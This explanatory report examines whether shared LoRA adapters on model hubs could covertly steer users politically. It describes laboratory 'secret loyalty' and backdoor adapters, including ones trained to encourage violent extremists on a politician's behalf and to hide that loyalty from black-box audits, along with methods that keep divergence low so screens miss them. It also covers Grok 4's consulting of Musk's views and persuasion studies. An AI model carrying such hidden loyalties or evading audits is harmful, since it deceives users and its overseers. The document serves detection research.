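# Screening shared fine-tuned adapters on model hubs for covert political steering

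## What are adapters and model hubs, and what would covert political steering be?

A language model is a computer program that produces text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training it on a large body of writing. Some developers publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and change the model. Many people who change such a base model share only an adapter, a small file of added weights that alters the base model's behaviour when someone loads the two together. People upload and download these files on sites called model hubs. The best known is Hugging Face, which lists close to three million models. Another is Civitai, used mostly for image generators.

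An adapter might teach a model medical vocabulary or a company's house style. It could also make a model favour a politician, a party or a state while the adapter's page on the hub describes a general assistant. Screening is any check a hub might use to tell such an adapter from harmless ones.

### How an adapter changes a model

Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further on examples of the behaviour someone wants, such as a few thousand questions with good answers. Each example slightly adjusts the model's weights to make the wanted answer more likely. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so each fine-tuned version is as large as the original, which for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, meant 350 gigabytes.

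Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed the cheaper method that most adapters now use, low-rank adaptation. Much of what a language model does is multiply lists of numbers by weight matrices. Take one such matrix W, with d rows and k columns. LoRA leaves W frozen and trains two thin matrices beside it: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, and it is much smaller than d or k. The product BA has the same shape as W, so the two can simply be added:

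W' = W + BA

With the adapter, the layer outputs Wx + BAx for an input x. B starts at zero, so the adapter changes nothing until training on the examples adjusts it. Hu and colleagues also multiply BA by a constant that sets how strongly the adapter affects the output.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B and A hold 65,536 each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.8% of the original. However, BA can change the layer's output only within a space of 16 dimensions, while a full fine-tune could use all 4,096. In practice, this restriction matters little. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough for GPT-3, and their rank-4 adapter took 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the full model. A small file can therefore greatly change what a model writes.

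The numbers in an adapter file are also hard to interpret directly, because many different pairs of B and A give the same product. Multiplying B by any invertible r-by-r matrix and A by its inverse changes the numbers in the file but not the model's behaviour. For this reason, when Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) check public adapters in *Audit Before You Merge*, they measure the size of the reconstructed product rather than the size of either factor.

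Real adapters look much like the worked example. On 24 November 2026, Kliukovkin took a census of the Hugging Face repositories tagged as adapters of seven popular base models (*How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, 2026). Of the 7,077 with a readable configuration file, 7,051 were LoRA adapters. The median rank was 16, and three quarters adapted all seven main weight matrices in each block. For a base model with 8 billion weights, the median adapter file was 160 MiB, roughly 1% of the about 16 gigabytes the base model takes at two bytes per weight.

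### How many adapters there are

The best available count of adapters is *hf derivatives monthly*, a table hosted on Hugging Face that covers the 20 organisations whose models have the most derivatives. Its adapter column adds up to 225,716, of which 94,320 modify the Qwen models of the Chinese company Alibaba and 38,865 modify Google's models. The table is undated but probably comes from the spring or early summer of 2026, because its total for Qwen derivatives of every kind, 134,553, falls between two dated figures. Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 113,000 in March, and a later company report on the first seven months of 2026, quoted by Constellation Research, gave 151,448.

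The figure of 225,716 is a minimum for all adapters, because it omits those for every other organisation's models and the stock has kept growing. The later report has Qwen derivatives of all kinds increasing by 180 to 210 repositories a day. The figure also includes about 51,000 adapters for models from Black Forest Labs, Stability AI and Runway, which are mostly image generators, so the number of language-model adapters could be above or below 200,000. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) also gives only a rough count, "hundreds of thousands of LoRAs" on the site.

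### From upload to re-upload

An adapter's maker publishes it by creating a repository on the hub. The repository usually holds the weight file, a short configuration file that names the base model and the rank, and a model card, which is a description written by the uploader. Only the uploader is sure to know which examples were used in training. The weights and the description that the hub receives may not reveal what the model will say when a user asks it about an election.

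The hub then lists the adapter in its catalogue, which visitors can filter for adapters. Each adapter's page shows its tags, card, files and a discussion tab. Uploaders supply much of this information themselves. Kliukovkin notes that repository authors set the adapter tag, and 1,246 of the 8,530 repositories in the census had no configuration file in the expected place. Aharon and colleagues found a "code" adapter so close to zero that it did nothing, and another that was listed for use with Llama 3.1 but had been trained on the earlier Llama 3. They then sampled 80 public adapters and checked whether each matched its base model and whether it changed the weights appreciably. Only 7.5% passed. Of those that would load, 66% failed the base-model check, though many of these work properly on the version they were made for. These failures show carelessness and no sign of malice, but they also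 show that a listing guarantees little. Aharon and colleagues add that an adapter can pass both checks and still contain a backdoor.

Someone who downloads the file can load the adapter on top of a base model with the software library described in *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, a page of Hugging Face's documentation. Unlike someone who has only read the adapter's page on the hub, the downloader can put the same question to the model with and without the adapter and compare the answers. According to *Adapters as Data* (2026), a study of adapters for image generators, an adapter's behaviour is hard to predict before running it. The hub can count the download, but it does not see conversations on the downloader's own machine. If the downloader builds a chatbot on the model, the chatbot's users see only its answers and may never learn that an adapter is involved.

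Downloads are concentrated. In Kliukovkin's census, 1% of adapters received 30% of the downloads over the previous 30 days, and 10% received 51%.

The downloader may also merge the adapter, which means computing W' once and storing it in place of W. The merged model runs as fast as the original, but there is no longer a separate adapter file to examine. Someone who knows the exact base model can subtract W from W' to recover BA. If several adapters were merged, the subtraction yields only their sum, and the result is less exact if the model was also quantized, meaning its weights were rounded to save memory.

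Merging can dilute an adapter, since one common method adds each at half strength. One bad adapter can also degrade the merged model. Aharon and colleagues merged four adapters, one of them made for Llama 3, into Llama 3.1. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 21.7 percentage points, compared with 9.2 when all the adapters were properly matched. In a controlled comparison, the mismatched adapter accounted for essentially all of the difference.

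Finally, a new uploader puts the merged model back on the hub as a full-size model with a new name and a new card. Hugging Face reports that the share of downloads going to models from independent developers rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, and that individuals and small groups who quantize, adapt and redistribute base models now shape much of what ordinary users can run. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, which traces 1.86 million models on Hugging Face back to their parents, found sprawling family trees. A user at the end of one of these branches may be several uploads away from the only person who saw the training examples.

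### What makes steering covert

Covert political steering is trained behaviour that favours a political actor or position and that users have not been told about. The actor whose interests the model serves is called the principal, and may be a person, a party, a company or a state. Steering can also favour a position with no principal behind it, such as when a model plays down every argument for nuclear power.

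An adapter with an openly disclosed slant meets the first test but not the second. For example, an uploader might publish an adapter that argues as a committed socialist, say so on its page, and offer it to people who want to rehearse a debate. If the uploader changed the description to "helpful general assistant", the steering would be covert even though the file was identical. So nobody can tell from the weights alone whether steering is covert; someone has to find the slant and then compare it with what the page discloses.

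Re-uploading can turn a disclosed slant into a covert one. Suppose a second person merges the socialist adapter into a general chatbot and leaves the notice off the new page. The first uploader disclosed the slant, but nobody has disclosed it to the chatbot's users, so the merged model meets both tests. Neither test depends on intent, which a hub cannot observe. The base model's own leanings do not count either, because the tests apply only to the difference between the model with the adapter and the model without it.

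A secret loyalty is a narrower concept. In their 2026 position paper, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues define a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to its operators, auditors or users. They think governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with loyalties that a developer documents openly, but that secret ones call for technical defences because their makers design them to escape that scrutiny. Forethought, a research organisation, summarises the paper in *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, where the definition requires that someone deliberately caused the loyalty. Researchers, including Lamerton and Roger in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), have already built simple versions in open-weight models.

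A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a particular input, the trigger, switches on. The trigger might be a password, an odd phrase or a date, and without it the model behaves normally. A trigger can switch on a secret loyalty, but a backdoor doesn't have to serve any principal. A secret loyalty can also operate without a trigger.

### Two scales for hidden behaviour

Kwon and colleagues sort secret loyalties along two scales, which also work for covert steering in general. Activation breadth is the range of conditions under which the behaviour appears. At the narrow end is a trigger that the attacker has fixed in advance; at the broad end the model weighs every situation for a chance to help its principal. Action breadth is the freedom the model has in what it then does, from one set output to whatever it judges most useful. Four invented examples fall in different places:

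| Example | Activation breadth | Action breadth |
|---|---|---|
| The model describes one party in slightly warmer words wherever the party comes up | Broad | Narrow: a habit of wording |
| The model follows one state's account of a border dispute and is even-handed on everything else | Middling: one topic | Fairly narrow: a fixed line, phrased to suit the question |
| An odd phrase in the prompt makes the model produce a propaganda text | Narrow: one trigger | Narrow: one kind of output |
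| The model decides for itself when and how to help a politician, whether by leaving out a scandal or by recommending a friendly source | Broad | Broad |

The first row doesn't quite fit the scheme. Forethought describes the broad end of activation as "continuous, model-assessed context", but a tilt in wording is always present, without the model assessing anything. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* defines activation more loosely, as the range of conditions under which a loyalty shows itself. That definition covers this case better and is more useful for adapters. The third row is an ordinary backdoor. If the phrase instead let the model choose how to help its principal, the example would still have narrow activation but would move to the broad end of the action scale. Only the fourth row requires a model that can judge what would help.

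An example's place on the scales affects how a tester might find it. The first behaviour appears in every relevant answer, but so faintly that the tester has to compare many answers to detect it. A tester who asks about the border dispute will see the second at once, but needs some knowledge of the dispute to recognise it as a slant. A tester can ask thousands of questions without seeing the third if none of them contains the phrase.

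Three quantities describe how well such a test performs. The detection rate is the share of bad adapters that the test flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless adapters that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged adapters that are bad, and it depends on how common bad adapters are as well as on the test.

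## Has a hidden political loyalty been trained into an adapter?

Researchers have trained adapters with hidden political loyalties and published some of them. Nobody has publicly reported catching one that an uploader had hidden on a model hub.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, May 2026) reports the most thorough laboratory attempt. They trained adapters that make Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models serve one politician's interests. The resulting models are "model organisms", which researchers give a known hidden behaviour in order to test detection methods.

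### How Lamerton and Roger built the loyalty

The model encourages users with extreme views to act on them when doing so would help the politician, even through violence or sabotage, which is a much cruder form of loyalty than a tilt in wording. With everyone else it behaves as an ordinary assistant. The paper doesn't name the politician, but an earlier forum post, also titled *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, uses Emmanuel Macron in its examples. In these, the model gave encouragement and practical guidance to a user who hinted at violence on Macron's behalf. It suggested that a frustrated but peaceful user support political organisations, and it refused a user who wanted to do something drastic for Giorgia Meloni, the Italian prime minister.

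Lamerton and Roger call this loyalty narrow because they chose the response in advance and the model does not look for other ways to help. The condition is looser than a backdoor's trigger because the model must recognise a kind of user, whatever words they use.

Lamerton and Roger made adapters for models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. All were rank 16, the median in Kliukovkin's census, so rank alone would not make the file stand out. Other language models wrote the 60,237 training conversations, which fall into three groups. In one, the user is extreme on behalf of the favoured politician and the assistant goes along. In another, the conversation looks similar but the user is not extreme, and the assistant refuses. In the rest, the user is extreme on behalf of a different politician, and the assistant again refuses. The refusals teach the model when to keep the loyalty hidden. Training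 also penalised the model for drifting from the base model's answers on ordinary chat, taken from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

### How well the loyalty installed

Lamerton and Roger tested the adapters on conversations from a language model that had not written any of the training data. For each adapter, 200 conversations met the condition, 200 did not, and 100 had an extreme user but the wrong politician. Another language model judged whether the loyalty appeared.

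| Adapter | Loyal when the condition holds | Not loyal when the condition is absent | Not loyal to another politician | Divergence from base model on ordinary chat (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 70.0% | 98.0% | 99% | 0.0019 |
| 7 billion | 69.5% | 98.5% | 100% | 0.0043 |
| 32 billion | 70.0% | 97.5% | 100% | 0.0040 |
| 7 billion, trained without the refusals | 77.0% | 78.0% | 81% | 0.0052 |
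| 7 billion, loyalty data 12.5% of the mix | 61.5% | 100% | 100% | 0.0206 |
| 7 billion, loyalty data 6.25% | 64.5% | 98.5% | 100% | 0.0238 |
| 7 billion, loyalty data 3.125% | 55.5% | 100% | 100% | 0.0239 |

Model size made almost no difference, so an attacker does not need a large model. The 70% figures are probably a little high, because Lamerton and Roger checked 50 of the judge's decisions by hand and found five errors, all of them cases where it flagged loyalty that wasn't there.

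The fourth row shows the results without the refusals. The loyalty appeared slightly more often when it should, but it also spread beyond the intended cases. The model went along with extreme users in 39% of conversations where they were hostile to the politician, and it also favoured other politicians, mostly ones who resembled the intended one. A tester is therefore more likely to find the loyalty by chance if the attacker skips the refusals.

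The last three rows mix the loyalty data with increasing amounts of ordinary chat. The loyalty survived, but these runs don't show that a few loyalty examples are enough to instill it, because Lamerton and Roger kept the model's total exposure to the loyalty data at about 48,000 examples in each run.

The loyalty was also less reliable outside the test set. An automated auditor that was given the politician's name and the condition held 20 conversations with each model, and the three main models showed the behaviour in 40% to 50% of them. Of the diluted models, only the 6.25% version showed it, in three of its 20 conversations. The smallest untrained model gave similar-looking answers in 70% of its conversations, so at that size it is hard to distinguish loyalty from a general willingness to go along with extreme requests. Auditors that were not given the politician's name did far worse with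 the trained models.

### What a divergence of 0.006 nats means

The last column measures how much the adapter changes the model on text that has nothing to do with the loyalty. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Let P(v) be the probability that the base model gives to token v, and Q(v) the probability with the adapter loaded. The Kullback–Leibler divergence at that step is

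KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) ln( P(v) / Q(v) )

where the sum runs over all tokens. It is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they separate. Lamerton and Roger averaged it over the response tokens in WildChat conversations. The unit is the nat, which simply means that the logarithm is the natural one.

If the base model is split evenly between two words and the adapter moves the split to 55:45, the divergence is 0.005 nats. An average below 0.006 is therefore about the same as shifting every evenly split choice by five percentage points, and most people reading the two models' answers would not notice the difference.

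Other adapters can drift much further. *r2_rep*, by the Hugging Face user bookxd (2026), reports 0.105 nats for an adapter trained with the same kind of penalty to recommend a fictional software vendor, and 0.845 nats for a similar adapter trained without the penalty. In the two-word example, 0.845 nats would take an even split to about 95:5. The comparison is rough, since the test conversations differ, but it suggests that Lamerton and Roger's figure is low because they trained their adapter to keep it low, and an attacker can do the same.

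An obvious screen that takes little compute is for a hub to run ordinary prompts through the model with and without each adapter, then inspect the adapters that change its output the most. An adapter with a narrow loyalty would rank near the bottom of that list, probably below many harmless adapters meant to change ordinary answers. The average difference between the two models would also barely reflect the conversations that trigger the loyalty. If one response token in 10,000 came from such a conversation, and the models differed there by a huge 5 nats, the average would rise by only 0.0005 nats.

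Flagging adapters that change the model suspiciously little would probably not help much, because it would also catch harmless but ineffective ones, such as Aharon and colleagues' "code" adapter. An uploader could also raise the divergence by combining the loyalty with a real skill. The diluted adapters diverged about five times as much as the main 7-billion-parameter one and still kept the loyalty.

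### Why a fixed trigger is quicker to install

Lamerton and Roger also used the same method to train an ordinary backdoor into the 7-billion-parameter model. An odd sentence about being fed up with a sunset triggered a declaration of love for the politician. The backdoor rarely worked with 640 training samples, nearly always worked with 832, and reached 100% by 896. The loyalty reached 70% only with the full file of about 60,000 samples.

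They attribute the gap to the complexity of the behaviour, which seems right but incomplete. The backdoor links one string of words to another, whereas the loyalty requires the model to infer what the user intends and which politician would benefit, and then hold a conversation accordingly.

However, the ratio of nearly 70 to 1 overstates the difference. At around 1,000 samples the backdoor also misfired on 21% of inputs without the trigger, and it took 16,000 samples to bring that down to 1%. If the attacker wants the behaviour to stay hidden when the trigger is absent, the fairer comparison is 16,000 samples with 60,000. Part of the remaining difference may come from the content, since declaring love for a politician is harmless, while encouraging violence requires overcoming the base model's training to refuse. Lamerton and Roger did not test a mild loyalty against a mild backdoor, so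 their experiment can't show how much of the difference comes from content.

A backdoor has a definite trigger that a defender might reconstruct. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that a secret loyalty has no such pattern, because the model acts when it judges the moment to be favourable. That describes a fully general loyalty, which Lamerton and Roger did not build. Their model acts on a condition that they could state in a sentence, but that a user can meet in countless different wordings. The attacker needs extra training data, but this is not much of a barrier when language models can write it.

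### Loyalty adapters on Hugging Face

Several researchers have uploaded models with hidden loyalties, labelled as such, to Hugging Face. Some came out of Apart Research's *Secret Loyalties Hackathon* (2026), a weekend event in July 2026 that Lamerton's organisation, Formation Research, helped run.

In the most relevant hackathon entry, *Secret-loyalty model organisms (Track 1)*, the user xero91 published ten rank-16 adapters for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model. Four favour nation-states, two favour corporations, two favour ideologies or movements, one favours a political leader and one favours an AI company executive. Each adapter frames a narrow topic in its principal's favour without disclosing the loyalty. This is much closer to everyday political steering than incitement to violence is. Each comes with a control adapter trained the same way but without the loyalty.

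The political-leader adapter showed its bias in 75% of the cases where it should have and stayed neutral in 90% of the cases where the condition was absent. The nation-state adapters activated in 92% to 100% of cases. These numbers come from very little testing. A rate of 0.917, which is 11 out of 12, appears four times among the ten adapters. The card also omits the principals' names, so a downloader learns that an adapter favours some political leader but not which one.

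An older and larger set contains the closest published example of a geopolitical slant. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used rank-64 adapters to build 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The versions cover 14 hidden behaviours, one of which is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour in two ways, training some versions on 3,000 conversations that showed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess when asked. They also released versions based on the smaller Qwen 3 14B. The Hugging Face account auditing-agents lists 154 models, many with an AuditBench behaviour in the file name, such as "animal_welfare" or "emotional_bond".

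It is unclear how strongly training instilled the pro-Russian preference. Sheshadri and colleagues found that all of their Llama versions showed the intended behaviour more than the untrained model did, but they tested the models with an instruction to play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4. Kane, Jiao and colleagues later set a stricter standard for the Qwen versions before using them in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026). On prompts meant to elicit the behaviour, a model had to show it more than half the time and exceed the untrained model by at least 20 percentage points. Seven of the 13 models they screened passed, but the pro-Russian one did not.

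That failure could mean that the preference is weak, in which case the adapter wouldn't steer anyone very far, or that it is real but too subtle for a judge to spot in single answers, which would be a problem for screening. Kane and colleagues did not design their test to distinguish between these possibilities. Either way, people who knew exactly what they were looking for could not show the preference clearly, and an ordinary user would have less chance of noticing it.

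Other hackathon uploads don't involve politics. The adapter from bookxd was meant to favour a fictional vendor only when the user worked in a regulated industry. After 1,372 training conversations, it recommended the vendor in 59% of prompts where that condition was absent, compared with 17% for a random choice among six vendors. This may mean that a preference is easy to train but hard to limit to the intended condition. However, the model card also describes this adapter as the reference without a loyalty, so the figure is weak evidence. In *Secret-Loyalty Model Organisms*, Shamsi released models that favour a soft-drink brand or promote *Shrek* as the greatest film. Shamsi merged the adapters into the base model before release, so a scanner that only opened adapter files would miss them.

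None of these uploads is covert as published, but someone who wanted a covert political adapter could copy one and write a new model card for it, without training anything.

### Cases outside the laboratory

The best-known early case, PoisonGPT, was also a demonstration. In July 2023 the French company Mithril Security edited GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. The company uploaded the result to Hugging Face under a misspelling of EleutherAI's name. The edit was a rank-one change to a single weight matrix, so it would fit in a very small adapter. PoisonGPT showed that an altered model could be hosted on a hub under a plausible name. But it contained only one false claim and did not serve the interests of any person or group, so it is weak evidence about whether a broader political loyalty would go unnoticed.

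The closest thing to such a loyalty in a widely used product appeared in July 2025 in Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering contested questions. In one answer about Israel and Palestine, 54 of its 64 citations referred to Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the behaviour on his first attempt by asking which side the model supported and requiring a one-word answer (Willison, *Grok*, 2025). The news agency AFP saw the same behaviour with a question about colonising Mars (*Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*, 2025).

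xAI's explanation, which Willison quoted a few days later, was that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, but knew that xAI had made it and so searched for what the company or Musk had said. The company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation, as reported in The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

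If that account is right, nobody caused the behaviour deliberately, so Forethought's definition of a secret loyalty does not cover it. No adapter was involved either. The episode is still useful for judging how such behaviour comes to light. Willison reproduced the searches two days after Grok 4's release, when many people were trying the model and could see its searches on screen. Obscure adapters have few users, and most don't display a search log.

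People also openly fine-tune models to change their politics. In 2023, the researcher David Rozado made RightWingGPT, which he named for its slant. In February 2025, the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and advertised that it had retrained the model to answer questions the original avoided because of Chinese censorship. These examples show that people have the skill and motive to change a model's politics, which makes a covert version more plausible but is not evidence that one exists.

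No one is known to have caught an adapter covertly steering users towards a political actor. The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* would have a stronger case with a real example, but it cites only laboratory models and one deployed model that consulted a particular person's views.

The lack of reports is more reassuring if someone was likely to have found such an adapter. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that at least one exists on a hub. The lack of reports should lower that to about 2% if there was a 90% chance that somebody would have caught and reported it by now, but only to 19% if there was a 5% chance. The true chance of detection seems closer to 5%. A finder would have to suspect an adapter, compare it with its base model on the right political questions and then publish the result. Because downloads are so concentrated,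 most adapters have few users who might try this.

A systematic search would provide much better evidence than the current lack of reported cases. If someone tested 3,000 randomly chosen adapters with a method that never missed a hidden loyalty, and found none, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about one adapter in 1,000 had one. On a hub with 225,716 adapters, up to about 225 could still have one.

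## How much could such an adapter change political opinions?

Such an adapter probably wouldn't change the average user's opinions much. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment in which a chatbot argued covertly against its users' views for two months. Support for the policy it argued about moved by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation. The chatbot followed a hidden instruction instead of using an adapter, but users would see much the same thing in either case, so the experiment is a close stand-in for a covert political adapter.

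### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez and colleagues built a chatbot app and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups and paid them to hold at least ten conversations a week for eight weeks. One group kept the ordinary chatbot. Another got a version instructed to argue against the person's own view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The third group also kept the ordinary chatbot but finished with one conversation in which a chatbot argued openly against their view.

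Covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale of agreement. The 1-percentage-point figure comes from treating one survey question, about a $1,500 monthly payment, as a yes-or-no vote. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the effect on votes could be zero. The open conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points on the scale. The 95% confidence interval for its 21-percentage-point effect runs from 16.9 to 24.9 points.

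One obstacle was that basic income rarely came up. The covert chatbot mentioned it in only 3.4% of conversations, and after five weeks just a third of its users had seen a mention. Velez and colleagues then added an economic news story and suggested topics to the app, but 40% of the group still never saw a mention. Other subjects would have been harder still, since economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion.

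More mentions might not have helped, though. Counting only the people the chatbot reached, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of that of the open conversation. Participants whose earlier chats suggested many openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with few, but their views changed no more. The messages were probably too slight. The sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

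### What open persuasion can do

Other experiments with open persuasion report smaller numbers than 21 points, mostly because they use different units. Velez and colleagues counted people who went from not supporting the policy to supporting it, while most other researchers report the average change on a scale from 0 to 100. On that scale, their open conversation moved people by about 12 points and the covert chatbot by about 1.

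Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. A conversation of about nine minutes moved opinion by 9.4 points on average, and they estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would move it by 15.9 points. After a month, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

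Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make open-weight models more persuasive, as an adapter's maker might want to do. Fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations added only 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. In a more effective method, the model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and a second model, trained to predict changes of opinion, picked the best. This increased the persuasive effect of a version of Llama with 8 billion weights from about 6 points to 9. But the selection happens while the chatbot is running, which someone who uploads only an adapter doesn't control. An uploader could train an adapter to imitate the chosen replies, but the researchers did not test this. This evidence suggests that it is easier to give an adapter a political slant than to make it unusually persuasive.

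A capable base model may already argue well enough to change political opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters. In the fundraising experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by about 7. AI's advantage in changing opinions seems to come from the volume of text it produces. When the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of human messages, its effect fell by 4.2 points and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. A covert adapter that only adds an occasional remark would lose most of this advantage.

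The effects also fade. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. An adapter in daily use could keep repeating its message, but the weekly surveys by Velez and colleagues showed no clear sign that effects built up over time.

Votes for candidates may be harder to change than views on policy. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots that campaigned for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 US election. The 2,306 participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Intentions to vote for Harris rose by 2.1 points after a conversation with the pro-Harris chatbot, and intentions to vote for Trump rose by 1.4 points after one with the pro-Trump chatbot. The effects were larger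 in Canada and Poland, where people who talked to one candidate's chatbot were 6 to 10 points more likely to choose that candidate than people who talked to the rival's. The same comparison in the United States gives 2 to 3 points. By comparison, Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than 1 point.

### Covert bias when the task is political

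Covert bias has a much larger effect when people use the chatbot to work on a political question. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) recruited 299 American Democrats and Republicans and gave each a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot without mentioning bias. In one task, participants learned about obscure policies and then gave their opinions. In another, they played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services, and discussed their plan with the chatbot before finalizing it.

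Democrats who used the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal chatbot cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. These changes are measured from each person's first draft, so they include any shift a neutral chatbot would also have caused, but most differed significantly from the changes in the neutral group. In the other task, opinions moved significantly towards the chatbot's side in five of eight comparisons with the neutral group. The exceptions were Republicans who discussed conservative policies with the conservative chatbot, and members of both parties who discussed liberal policies with the liberal one. On those liberal policies, even the neutral chatbot moved people in the liberal direction.

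About 54% of the people with a biased chatbot recognised the bias, but Fisher and colleagues found no sign that this protected them. The sample was small for that comparison, but research on writing assistants suggests the same. In two experiments with 2,582 people, described in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, biased autocomplete suggestions shifted writers' own attitudes towards the AI's position. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* puts the shift at nearly half a point on a five-point scale, about as much as the open conversation about basic income did. The Transmitter reports that warning people beforehand made no difference, and most users thought the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

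Secrecy alone does not explain why eight weeks of covert argument had so little effect. In a side experiment during the first four weeks, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which covertly praised social media to some of them and gave the others a balanced view. The praise moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of covert argument in ordinary use and a little under half the effect of the open conversation. These ratios are rough because the topics differ, but getting people to discuss the subject at all seems to matter more than whether the persuasion is open.

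Timing accounts for some of the remaining difference. Fisher and colleagues measured decisions minutes after the conversation, while many of the remarks about basic income were days or weeks old by the final survey. Among people whose conversations offered an opening to bring up basic income in the 24 hours before that survey, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, nearly three times the overall figure, though these people may have differed from the others in other ways.

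An adapter with a general partisan slant would have more chances to influence users than one that promotes a single cause. In one week of September 2026, about 5.75% of American conversations with Anthropic's Claude touched on politics, policy or social issues, compared with 0.51% on elections or voting. However, testers could also detect a general slant on more topics.

### How many votes could one adapter change?

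Suppose an adapter ends up in several chatbots that have 100,000 regular users between them, and 20,000 of those users vote in the same referendum. Four million people vote, and one side loses by 10,000 votes, or 0.25 percentage points. These figures are invented. Suppose also that the 1-point effect applies to all 20,000 voters and lasts until polling day, and that each changed vote switches sides, which alters the margin by two votes.

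The adapter then changes 20,000 × 0.01 = 200 votes, which moves the margin by 400, or 4% of what the losing side needs. The 1-point effect is an average that includes people who never saw a mention, so the calculation doesn't reduce it again for limited exposure. It also excludes any effect the unmodified models have. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary models also steer advice towards their own positions.

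| Assumed effect | Votes changed among 20,000 voters | Change in margin | Users needed to erase a 10,000-vote margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point (covert, best estimate) | 200 | 400 | 2.5 million |
| 3.7 points (covert, top of the confidence interval) | 740 | 1,480 | about 680,000 |
| 21 points (every user has an open persuasive conversation) | 4,200 | 8,400 | about 120,000 |

The last row is unrealistic for a covert adapter, because people would soon notice a chatbot that lectured every user on a referendum.

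The estimate is similar for an adapter that acts only when users bring up an election. If the 20,000 voters each have ten conversations a week for eight weeks, they have 1.6 million conversations in total. At Claude's rate of 0.51%, about 8,200 of these concern elections or voting. If each of those involves a different person and changes voting intentions by 2 points, as in the American experiment by Lin and colleagues, the adapter changes about 160 votes.

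Both estimates are probably too high for an ordinary adapter. Few adapters are likely to reach 100,000 people, and those people may live in many countries. Participants in the basic-income experiment also received payments and suggested topics to keep them talking. But Velez and colleagues deliberately restrained their chatbot, and a bolder one might persuade more people before anyone exposed it. Small contests are also easier to swing. If 100 votes decide a council seat, an adapter with a 1-point effect would need 5,000 local voters among its users to change the result. That is conceivable for a city's own information service but not for a general chatbot with users worldwide.

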